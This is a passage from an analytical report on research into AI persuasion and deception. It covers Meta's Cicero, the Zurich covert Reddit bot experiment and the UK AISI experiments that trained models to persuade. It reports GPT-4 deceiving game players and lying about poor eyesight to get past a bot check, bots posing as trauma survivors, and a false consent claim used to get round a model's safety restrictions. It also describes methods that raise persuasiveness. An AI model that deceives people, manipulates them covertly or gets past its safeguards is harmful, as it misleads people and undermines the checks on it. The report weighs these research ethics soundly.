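| Conversations from Cicero's games | Public where the other player consented |
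| Human games used for training | Not in the public release |

Meta also invited researchers to submit proposals for access to data. The password let Meta refuse people access, an option OpenAI gave up when it published the full GPT-2. But the documentation doesn't explain how Meta decided whom to trust. The licence on the models forbids commercial use but not manipulation, and a criminal who had the files would probably ignore it.

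So the researchers regulated themselves mainly by building honesty measures into the system, protecting players' privacy and writing a warning. None of these stopped or delayed the project. The honesty measures would do little against deliberate misuse, because anyone with the code could remove them.

### Whether Cicero advanced a dangerous skill

Meta tried to make Cicero honest, but it still misled people, and Park and colleagues expect other developers to have the same trouble. They link deceptive AI to fraud and election tampering, and want the law to treat systems capable of deception as high risk or ban them. Under that proposal, a Diplomacy program could face the same sort of regulation as a system that makes decisions about people's lives.

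Defenders answer that bluffing in a game that allows it is not evidence of a wider danger. Vice points out that Cicero could see the whole board and knew all the rules, advantages nobody has in real diplomacy. Its planner also needed to predict only a limited set of moves. Someone who wanted to adapt Cicero to trick a pensioner would lack such complete information and would have to write a new planner.

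Cicero also seems to have won more through tactics than through conversation. It won 20 of the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organised, although it succeeded at persuasion only half as often as people. They also had copies of Cicero play each other, some with normal messages, some with restricted ones and some with none. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 territories, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games don't show what conversation achieves against people, who might refuse to help a silent partner. But Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

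This is good evidence that Cicero itself was not a dangerous manipulator, but it is less reassuring about the research. Meta said in its announcement that Cicero could only play Diplomacy, but that the technology behind it was relevant to many real-world applications. On its project page, Meta predicted agents that would negotiate on people's behalf. If the method transfers well enough for that, it probably also transfers well enough for a company to use it against its customers. If Meta counts the wider uses as a benefit of publishing, it can't dismiss the wider misuses on the grounds that Diplomacy is only a game.

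Publication also helped people who study deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues could test Meta's claims because Meta had released the system and given them access to more than 40,000 games. The US military's research agency, DARPA, supported their work. Some of the same researchers used Cicero as an adviser, and in a dozen games its advice helped novices compete with experienced players. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a detector built from Cicero's reward model, the part that estimates how good a position is. The detector flags a proposal as likely deceptive if it would help the proposer and hurt the listener.

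A similar detector might warn someone about a bad business deal, but it would be harder to build. Diplomacy has a score, so a program can estimate what each player could gain or lose. Someone buying a house may care about the price, the moving date and the neighbours, and no public record shows how much weight they give each. A defender would need to know this for every customer, while a fraudster can target the people whose wishes are easiest to guess.

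### What general-purpose models can do

Cicero needed a specially built planner and millions of messages from one game, but general-purpose language models can take part in negotiations without either. Park and colleagues already had examples of deception by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. In a game with a hidden killer, it eliminated players while convincing the survivors that it was innocent. In a test of whether it could get past a website's check for bots, it persuaded a person to complete the check for it by claiming to have poor eyesight.

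By 2026 researchers were also testing general-purpose models on Diplomacy by giving them a written description of the board. The game tests planning, bargaining and deception together, whereas most tests of language models measure one skill at a time and can miss strategies that appear only when several models deal with each other. For example, a model might be good at arithmetic and polite conversation but still reveal the lowest price it would accept in a negotiation.

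Cicero was weak at persuasion, succeeding half as often as other players could. In the 2026 fundraising experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, with only written instructions, raised average donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. The two experiments measured different things, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement, but they suggest that poor persuasion no longer limits what someone could build.

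Asking for a donation is still easier than bargaining. The donors in the experiment had no counteroffer to make or secret price to protect, and could lose only a small bonus. A negotiator has to work out what the other side will accept and decide when to walk away, which the 2017 bots did badly with real people. Cicero's planner handled this kind of problem within Diplomacy, and its code is public. A developer who wanted to combine a persuasive model with a planner could start from Cicero's method, but would have to adapt the planner to each new setting.

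## The University of Zurich's undisclosed persuasion experiment on Reddit

Meta didn't tell Cicero's 82 opponents that they were playing against a program, but the players risked little more than losing a game. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team that had planned its work at the University of Zurich ran a covert test on people discussing their real political and moral views on Reddit, a discussion website. The researchers posted arguments written by language models under the names of invented users. An ethics committee they consulted beforehand had advised them to follow the website's rules, which they then broke.

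### The experiment

The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView (CMV), a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Someone posts an opinion, and other members try to change their mind. A poster who is even partly persuaded awards the reply a "delta", and these deltas create a public record of who persuaded whom.

In *Can AI Change Your View?*, an unsigned summary of their results, the researchers describe this procedure:

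1. Software discarded any post that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions.
3. In the personalised condition, a language model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier contributions and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Language models wrote 16 possible replies.
5. Another model chose between them in a knockout tournament.
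6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

A researcher also read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. The table shows how often the replies earned a delta.

| Who wrote the reply | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post and the poster's guessed traits | 18% | 13–25% |
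| AI, generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | The post, and extra training on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| People | – | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that language models can be highly persuasive outside the laboratory. The models' personalised replies did better than 99% of the individual forum members they were compared with. The researchers wrote that this approached thresholds experts associate with existential risk from AI. Awards on a forum whose members come to have their views challenged are weak evidence for such a large claim.

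The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The researchers left out more than half of the posts they replied to (583 of 1,061) because the posts later disappeared from the forum. A post that disappears early has less time to produce a delta, so leaving these out probably raised the AI's success rate. The researchers don't explain whether they treated the human replies in the same way. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or just under 8%. That is still well above 3%, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

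Profiling the posters, the most intrusive part of the experiment, produced no good evidence that personalisation works. The personalised replies beat the generic ones by about one percentage point, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers did not control for trolls or other bots, so some of the accounts they persuaded may have been automated. A delta also records only what someone wrote at the time, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the change of mind lasted.

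### Invented lives

The bots often claimed personal experience of the subject. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Another posed as a trauma counsellor. According to The Decoder, a bot arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy claimed to have been a surrogate mother.

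Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the bot's comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. In 42.9% of these comments, the bot claimed some identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma. A language model labelled the comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors.

The researchers pointed out in their defence that they hadn't written any of the comments. But they had read each one before it appeared, so they knew that no rape survivor or counsellor was behind the account. They let posters believe otherwise to see whether the arguments would persuade them. The researchers therefore deceived the posters, whether or not a language model can intend anything.

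The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. A story about working in a shelter may persuade someone because they trust the person telling it, even if the argument is poor. Human members can lie too, but honest ones can draw only on experiences they have had. The experiment partly compared them with a program that could invent relevant personal experience for every topic.

The researchers also falsely told a model that the users it was profiling had "provided informed consent", and said it need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces these instructions. Alpert and Adams describe this as a way around the models' safety restrictions. The models might have done the profiling without the false claim, but a fraudster could make the same claim.

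### What the ethics committee advised

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024. The application covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussions about values. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, only one involved AI bots. The researchers later told the moderators that the rules allowed a group application even if the details of each study weren't settled. The committee may therefore not have seen a full design.

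Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports the university's account of the advice. The committee considered the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers:

- justify their approach better;
- inform participants as much as possible;
- comply fully with the platform's rules.

r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI-generated comments, so the researchers could not have followed the platform's rules and run the experiment as they did. But the committee's recommendations were not legally binding, and the university held the researchers responsible for what they did. The researchers still described the study as approved. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports their claim that the committee had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. The committee's advice to inform participants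 "as much as possible" may allow for that, since it could mean telling them afterwards, but its advice to comply fully with the rules leaves much less room for an exception.

The forum's moderators, who had read the ethics documents the researchers gave them, said the committee had authorised arguments based on values. They said the researchers switched to personalised arguments during the experiment without consulting the committee again. A committee that expected a bot to argue from values would have had little reason to ask about profiling or a bot posing as a trauma counsellor.

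It also became unclear who was responsible for the study. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the Reddit study only afterwards, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it at the time. The researchers were citing the university's review as evidence that the work was ethical, while the university maintained that the work wasn't its own. The university still issued a formal warning to the principal investigator, though it is unclear what effect this could have on someone who had already left.

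### How the experiment came to light

Reddit's automated systems were the first to interfere. Ho reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts and that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them from other users within two weeks. Reddit had detected suspicious accounts but says it didn't know they belonged to an experiment. The other 13 accounts posted for months, making about 10 to 15 comments a day in total.

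Logan MacGregor, a member who later became a moderator, told the podcast Community Signal that he had identified one of the accounts as a bot and suspected a foreign government was behind it, but he didn't report it. The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and took this as a sign of how well bots could blend in. But some users may have noticed without complaining, as MacGregor did.

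The researchers themselves revealed the experiment to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, as they had planned. They admitted breaking the forum's rule, apologised, and argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. MacGregor, by then a moderator, found them "extremely forthcoming" when the moderators asked for the list of accounts and the ethics documents. But nobody outside the research team had stopped the experiment, and by the time it was disclosed, nobody could refuse to take part.

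The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise, review how the study had been approved, require researchers to get moderators' permission in future, and do what it could to prevent publication. The chair of the ethics committee replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would be stricter, including by coordinating with online communities before a study began. The committee had no legal power to block publication, and the university thought that blocking it would be wrong because the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate to the importance of the findings.

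On 26 April, the moderators told the forum's members what had happened and listed the accounts in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit would make formal legal demands. By 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish, which the university said was their own choice. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and permanently stopped using the data.

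The university's private review left publication open, but the plan to publish ended within days of the public announcement. Bad press and lawyers were probably not the only reasons. The members' anger was also new evidence about harm, and the researchers mentioned it in their apology. But they could have learned much of this by asking the moderators before they started.

Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo in 2025 that she hadn't opened a formal investigation, partly because she first had to establish whether the university or individuals were responsible. In June 2026, Jaidka and Ahmed wrote that the researchers still hadn't been publicly identified. As of early December 2026, the commissioner's office, Reddit's legal demands and the wider investigation the university promised appear to have produced no public outcome.

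### Whether the researchers needed secrecy

The researchers' main defence was that studies with consent can't show how people would behave when faced with real bad actors. They argued that people who know they are in a persuasion experiment may be on their guard, while a propagandist's targets get no warning. They also noted that members of this forum ask for arguments against their own views, and that the experiment's comments were a tiny share of the forum's roughly 7,000 posts a day. Notebookcheck quotes an email in which they claimed that the study's potential benefits "substantially outweigh its risks".

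The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum. According to Alpert and Adams, OpenAI recruited testers to evaluate the posts. This avoided deceiving forum members, but a paid tester who finds an argument convincing hasn't necessarily changed a belief of their own. The researchers were right about this limitation, but there are ways to study belief change without secretly experimenting on strangers.

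Researchers can get people's consent without telling them everything about a study. Swissinfo notes that studies of misinformation sometimes disguise their purpose until the end. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used a chatbot that covertly argued against users' opinions for eight weeks, but the participants had consented to take part in research. The Zurich team could have recruited members who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from AI. This would have been slower and might have attracted unusually trusting people, but the posters would at least have had a choice.

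Such a study would also have needed the cooperation of the moderators, who have written that they would have refused permission for the experiment the researchers actually ran. That is a poor reason not to ask, because the moderators told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and they had taken part in other studies. They objected to researchers manipulating members instead of just observing them.

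In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst, one of the experiment's critics, says a committee might still allow a study without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the drawbacks. The researchers must then tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. If the study takes place in a community, they also need permission from whoever is in charge of it, as they would from the head of a school.

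The Reddit experiment does badly by this standard. Hurst thinks the fake trauma counsellor probably took it out of the low-risk category, and the forum's moderators had not agreed to the study. Telling them months later did not give each poster the chance to withdraw. She admits that she is judging in hindsight and might not have predicted the fake counsellor or abuse victim. But she would have required the moderators' permission, and that requirement alone would have prevented this version of the study.

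Hurst's comparison with a school also points to a harm that individual consent would not address. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. The researchers had considered whether a single comment might traumatise someone. Even if none did, thousands of people who never heard from a bot now had reason to doubt that the replies they got were written by people.

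In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research calls the experiment unethical but worries that companies will use the scandal as an excuse to shut out independent researchers. The coalition thinks companies are probably running many more unethical AI experiments, with even less oversight than scientists have, but gives no evidence of how many. It wants regulators and the technology industry to support transparency about experiments on the public.

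MacGregor is more sympathetic to the researchers than most of his fellow moderators. He thinks they meant well and had identified a real danger. He mainly blames a system in which an ethics board could see the plan but nobody had the authority to stop it.

### The missing question about misuse

Even if every member had agreed to take part, a propagandist could still have copied the method. The reviewers seem to have considered only the participants and the forum.

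The committee's three recommendations, as the university reported them, do not address how others might use the findings. When the university later defended publication, the risk it mentioned was trauma. The moderators opposed publication because it would encourage other researchers to experiment on communities without permission. Neither side is on record as asking whether publishing a tested method of covert persuasion would help people who wanted to persuade covertly.

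The researchers warned that malicious actors could sway public opinion or interfere in elections, and urged platforms to develop better ways to detect bots and verify content. They used this danger as a reason for doing the study, but didn't discuss whether it was also a reason to leave details out of their summary. The summary names the models and describes the profiling, the training data, the 16 drafts and the tournament.

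The experiment's findings probably helped propagandists only a little. The models were already available, and anyone could read the forum's old deltas. Some of the most useful findings for an attacker showed which methods to skip, since profiling people added almost nothing and the specially trained model did worse than ordinary ones. An attacker could also learn that 13 of the 34 accounts had stayed active.

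Reddit told Research Live that it had improved its detection tools because of the incident. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the bots cited outside sources and disagreed with posters much more often than people on the forum typically do. These patterns might help to identify similar accounts until someone instructs a bot to write differently.

The moderators argued that the experiment showed nothing new. If they were right, publishing it would have taught a propagandist little, but the experiment also had little benefit to justify the deception. The researchers believed their findings were important, which gives them a better case for having done the work but also a greater duty to think about who else would read it.

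Abandoning publication did little to keep the method secret. The researchers withdrew public access to their summary, but Retraction Watch had already downloaded a copy and put it online. The decision worked better as a penalty, because it denied them a journal article. A reviewer who had considered misuse in April 2024 could have suggested giving Reddit the full details privately and publishing only the success rates, but by the time the dispute became public, the researchers had shared their draft.

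## Government experiments that measured and increased AI persuasiveness

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recruited tens of thousands of consenting participants for its experiments, although the Zurich researchers thought that experiments with consent couldn't show how people would respond to real propagandists. To find out how much difference training makes, AISI's researchers also trained language models to be more persuasive than ordinary ones, which the Zurich team had tried and failed to do.

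### The 2025 experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, describes three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some people joined more than one experiment, so there were 42,357 unique participants.

The participants were all adults in the UK. They rated how much they agreed with a political statement, from 0 to 100, then discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them. Afterwards they rated the statement again, and the researchers compared their average rating with that of a control group who had not had a persuasive conversation. Because the comparison used averages, an effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot and the rest did not move.

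When the researchers told models only to be as persuasive as possible, the effect was 8.3 points. Telling them to supply plenty of facts and evidence raised it to 10.6. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked worse than giving them no strategy. Personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points. The Zurich team also found no clear benefit from profiling.

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing in the initial training would make a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

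### Training a model to persuade

The first experiment gave the researchers tens of thousands of conversations and a record of how far each participant's opinion had moved. They used this data to train a reward model, which estimates how persuasive a reply will be. In the later experiments, a language model drafted several replies at each turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

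The table shows how much this helped. "Open" models are those whose weights anyone can download.

| Models | Effect without the reward model | Gain from adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, average | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Smallest open model tested this way | About 6 points | About 3 points |
| Commercial models, average | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the small model had become at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive system. This is the worrying case because many models of this size can run on a laptop, beyond any company's control.

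The commercial models gained much less. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose between. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference.

### Why accuracy fell

The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims the persuaders made. Its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share was lower for some of the most persuasive systems. Adding the reward model to the open models reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts lowered accuracy more. With that instruction, the share of accurate claims from the newer version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

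AISI's post about the results, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model pushed to produce more and more facts may run out of good ones. In a part of the experiments that supports this, researchers told a large open model to use made-up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be a side effect of saying more rather than what persuades people.

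The university team in the earlier example, which rewards its chatbot for bringing in donations, might therefore end up misinforming donors without intending to. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

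### Whether measuring requires building

The usual defence of a safety institute making a system more dangerous is that nobody can measure what a determined person could do with a model without trying it. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) give a general version of this argument in *The PPOu Framework*. They divide the assessment of malicious use into three questions: whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether people actually use it that way.

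When testers fail to get a harmful ability out of a model, the model may lack the ability or the testers may have prompted it badly. Goldstein and Sastry point out that training the model towards the ability reduces this uncertainty, because a model that still fails is unlikely to succeed without the training.

Anyone who tested AISI's small model as published would have measured an effect of about 6 points and concluded that it was a weak persuader. Training raised the effect to about 9 points. An attacker could achieve the same 3-point gain, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted its size.

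But the defence covers only some of the research. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, both built by OpenAI, had already shown that post-training matters more than size. Researchers can also warn people that chatbots are persuasive without training a new one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven existing models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

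The finding about people with small budgets did require building a new persuasive AI. It is also the finding that would interest those people most. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged this danger in the *Science* paper, writing that actors with limited computing could use these techniques to get around the safeguards on commercial models, for example to promote radical ideologies or stir up unrest in rival countries.

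Forge, who raised questions about defensive weapons earlier in this debate, would want to know which protection depended on the stronger model. AISI says that understanding what makes AI persuasive is essential for designing safeguards and standards, and it recommends robust evaluation and transparency about training. These are sensible aims, but its post doesn't name a safeguard that anyone built with the reward model or tested against it.

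### Competing with champion debaters

The fundraising experiment was the last of four that AISI's researchers ran between October 2025 and May 2026. In the other three, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. This time they gave commercial models written instructions instead of training models to persuade. The table shows the results on the same 0–100 scale, relative to a non-political chat.

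| Human persuaders | Who they were | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Online workers, chosen without regard to skill | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 canvassers | Professionals from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

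To help the human debaters perform well, the researchers let them choose the policy questions, paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of debaters.

Next, the researchers built a coaching tool for 43 of the debaters. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. This was also research on how to increase persuasiveness, but in people rather than AI. The debaters' effect rose by only 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

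The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. It normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits in place, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. As in 2025, the persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

Listeners' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Advising them to distrust anyone who seemed dishonest would therefore have protected them very little.

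A messaging platform might use the finding about speed by limiting how much an account can write per minute. That would remove AI's lead over the best humans in each conversation. But an AI held to human speed was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and a fraudster could have it talk to thousands of people at once.

The effects had largely faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A propagandist would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote, or reach them repeatedly. AI's threefold lead over the canvassers in donations was also no longer detectable, though the charity had already received the earlier donations.

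### How much harm to expect outside an experiment

AISI paid its participants to talk about politics. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Kalla instead studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom-built assistant, first normally for four weeks and then in an eight-week test. One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

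| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion, converted to a 0–100 scale | About 1 point | About 12 points |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had an effect close to the one AISI found, which is good evidence that AISI's figures are not an artifact of its method. The covert effect was about a tenth as large, and the change in support for the monthly payment was too small to distinguish from zero.

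The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen the topic because it touches on jobs and money, and after five of the eight weeks they added features to encourage conversations about economics. Even so, 40% of the people with the covert assistant never saw basic income mentioned. But even those who saw the argument changed their views only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained case.

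Users of the covert assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that secretly steered its customers would risk losing some of them, and would risk losing more if it steered them more strongly.

This experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers only changed the assistant's instructions, rather than training it to persuade. In AISI's experiments, a reward model made the open models a third more effective. The same gain here would raise the effect of the covert arguments from about 1 point to about 1.3. Choosing better arguments would not get people to ask about basic income, though. Kalla and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

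The harm can also be measured in money. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the cost of persuading voters through chatbots and through ordinary campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. They estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Very roughly, a technique that moved people a third further for the same outlay would lower the chatbot cost to $36–57. For a campaign that already used a leading commercial model, where AISI's reward model added only about 6%, the cost would be $45–70. Either saving would help a campaign, but neither would transform an election. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

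None of this is very reassuring about fraud, because a fake charity can raise the subject itself in the first message and openly ask for a donation. Nobody has measured how many people would spend ten minutes chatting with a stranger who asks for money if no researcher were paying them, so the fundraising result gives the damage per conversation but not the number of conversations.

### What AISI held back

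The boards at Oxford and AISI that approved the fundraising experiment also approved the rest of this research, and a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) approved the 2025 experiments. Each of these institutions employed some of the researchers.

Participants gave informed consent. In 2025 the researchers told them in the consent form that they might talk to an AI, and debriefed them at the end. In 2026 the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model, but participants knew they were in a study and could leave it, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment.

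Consent didn't remove every risk to participants. Roughly one in five claims they read in 2025 was inaccurate, and some of them talked to the model instructed to make things up. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so some people probably kept opinions formed partly on false information. It is also uncomfortable for a government body to pay for machines to change citizens' minds about current policies. The researchers reduced this problem by using a politically balanced set of positions, so the experiments didn't push thousands of people towards one party.

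AISI's most distinctive precaution is its policy against sharing transcripts, which exists partly because someone could use them to train a persuasive model. The 2025 experiments had shown that this danger was real, since their reward model learned from conversations labeled with their effects. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues released the analysis code, measurements calculated from the transcripts, and the 24 example conversations.

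The 2025 release was similar, but the researchers cited privacy as their reason for withholding the raw conversations and didn't mention misuse. They published aggregated data, analysis code, the list of issues and the wording of the instructions. They also described all their code and replication materials as public, a phrase broad enough to include training code. They didn't mention the reward model in their statement on data and materials. AISI could not have released a working copy of it, because it was a version of GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI doesn't let customers download.

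Withholding the transcripts offers limited protection, because an attacker could pay people to talk to a chatbot and collect an equivalent set. At the £12 an hour that participants earned in 2026, every 10,000 nine-minute conversations would cost about £18,000 in wages, and the reward model was trained on several times that many conversations. The expense would deter a small gang but not a government. A large fraud operation might not need to pay anyone, because it already has its own messages and a record of who sent money.

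Other researchers have chosen to publish their materials. *DebateGPT*, a page from the Swiss digital trust centre C4DT, offers the code and data from an experiment that compared GPT-4's persuasiveness with that of human debaters. One institute's policy can't keep such material scarce if other groups publish theirs.

The policy also hinders honest researchers. Those building a detector for manipulative chatbots would want to see many examples of successful persuasion, and anyone who doubted AISI's fact-checking would want to repeat it on the original messages. AISI could meet both needs without handing over the files by letting approved outsiders run their analyses on its computers.

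### A warning that doubles as advice

When AISI published the *Science* paper, it wrote that there was little evidence of anyone using AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. By late 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues could cite reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI for two-way conversations. So the warning came while governments and platforms still had some time to prepare.

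The research also reached a wide audience. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* opened with the suggestion that chatbots, rather than door knocks and phone banks, could be the future of campaigning. That might make voters more careful, but it might also persuade campaign consultants to buy a chatbot. No choice of wording would prevent this, since both groups are responding to the fact that chatbots can persuade people.

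Reed Orchinik and David Rand found, in work cited by Kalla and colleagues, that a light-touch lesson in AI literacy gave people some protection against political persuasion by AI. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, which matters for legislators considering labels. Kalla and colleagues also propose that independent auditors regularly put the same questions to chatbots and watch for answers that become more political. Auditors could do this without a reward model or transcripts from AISI.

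AISI guarded the more difficult method of making a chatbot persuasive but published the finding that is easiest to misuse. It explained in a post that instructions to emphasise facts made models 27% more persuasive. That is a gain of about 2.3 points, the same as the average gain from the reward model on open models, and the instructions require no training data or programmer.

This is less serious than it looks, because telling a chatbot to use facts is a fairly obvious idea that many fraudsters would have tried without reading *Science*. Commercial models have also overtaken the trained laptop model. In the 2026 experiments they moved people by about 13 points with written instructions alone, compared with about 9 for the small model in 2025. The two sets of experiments used different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Someone who can get a commercial model to cooperate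 has little need for AISI's training method. The method is most useful to people whom the AI companies have shut out, provided they can find the data.

On balance, the case for publishing the main results is strong. Legislators, platforms and voters learned how large the effects are, that personal profiling adds little, and that the most persuasive systems tend to be less accurate. Most attackers learned something they could have quickly found out themselves. The case for publishing the technical detail is weaker. In the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that their estimate of the reward model's effect was probably too low, which readers needed to know to judge the danger. They then described a change to the method that would probably make it work better. Policymakers didn't need that sentence, but there is no record of a reviewer asking for its removal.

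## How AI companies treat persuasion in their own safety rules

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed professional canvassers at fundraising, but Anthropic's main safety policy sets no limit on how persuasive a model may be. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger until April 2025. Google has what it calls an exploratory threshold for manipulation. All three companies wrote their own rules and can change them.

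### What a safety framework does

In a safety framework, an AI developer names a few dangerous capabilities and promises precautions if its models acquire them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works like this:

1. OpenAI names a capability, such as hacking, and describes how it could lead to severe harm.
2. It sets two thresholds. A model at "High" would significantly increase an existing danger, and one at "Critical" could create a danger without precedent.
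3. It tests models before release. The testers use a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals.
4. An internal committee reviews the results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.
5. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs them during development too.

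Keeping these promises can delay a company's work. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the language software company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and paused many research jobs until they met stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

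OpenAI has no such threshold for persuasion, so however persuasive a model becomes, the framework doesn't require a pause.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The others were hacking, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "research categories", for dangers that need more study before anyone can set a proper threshold. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether.

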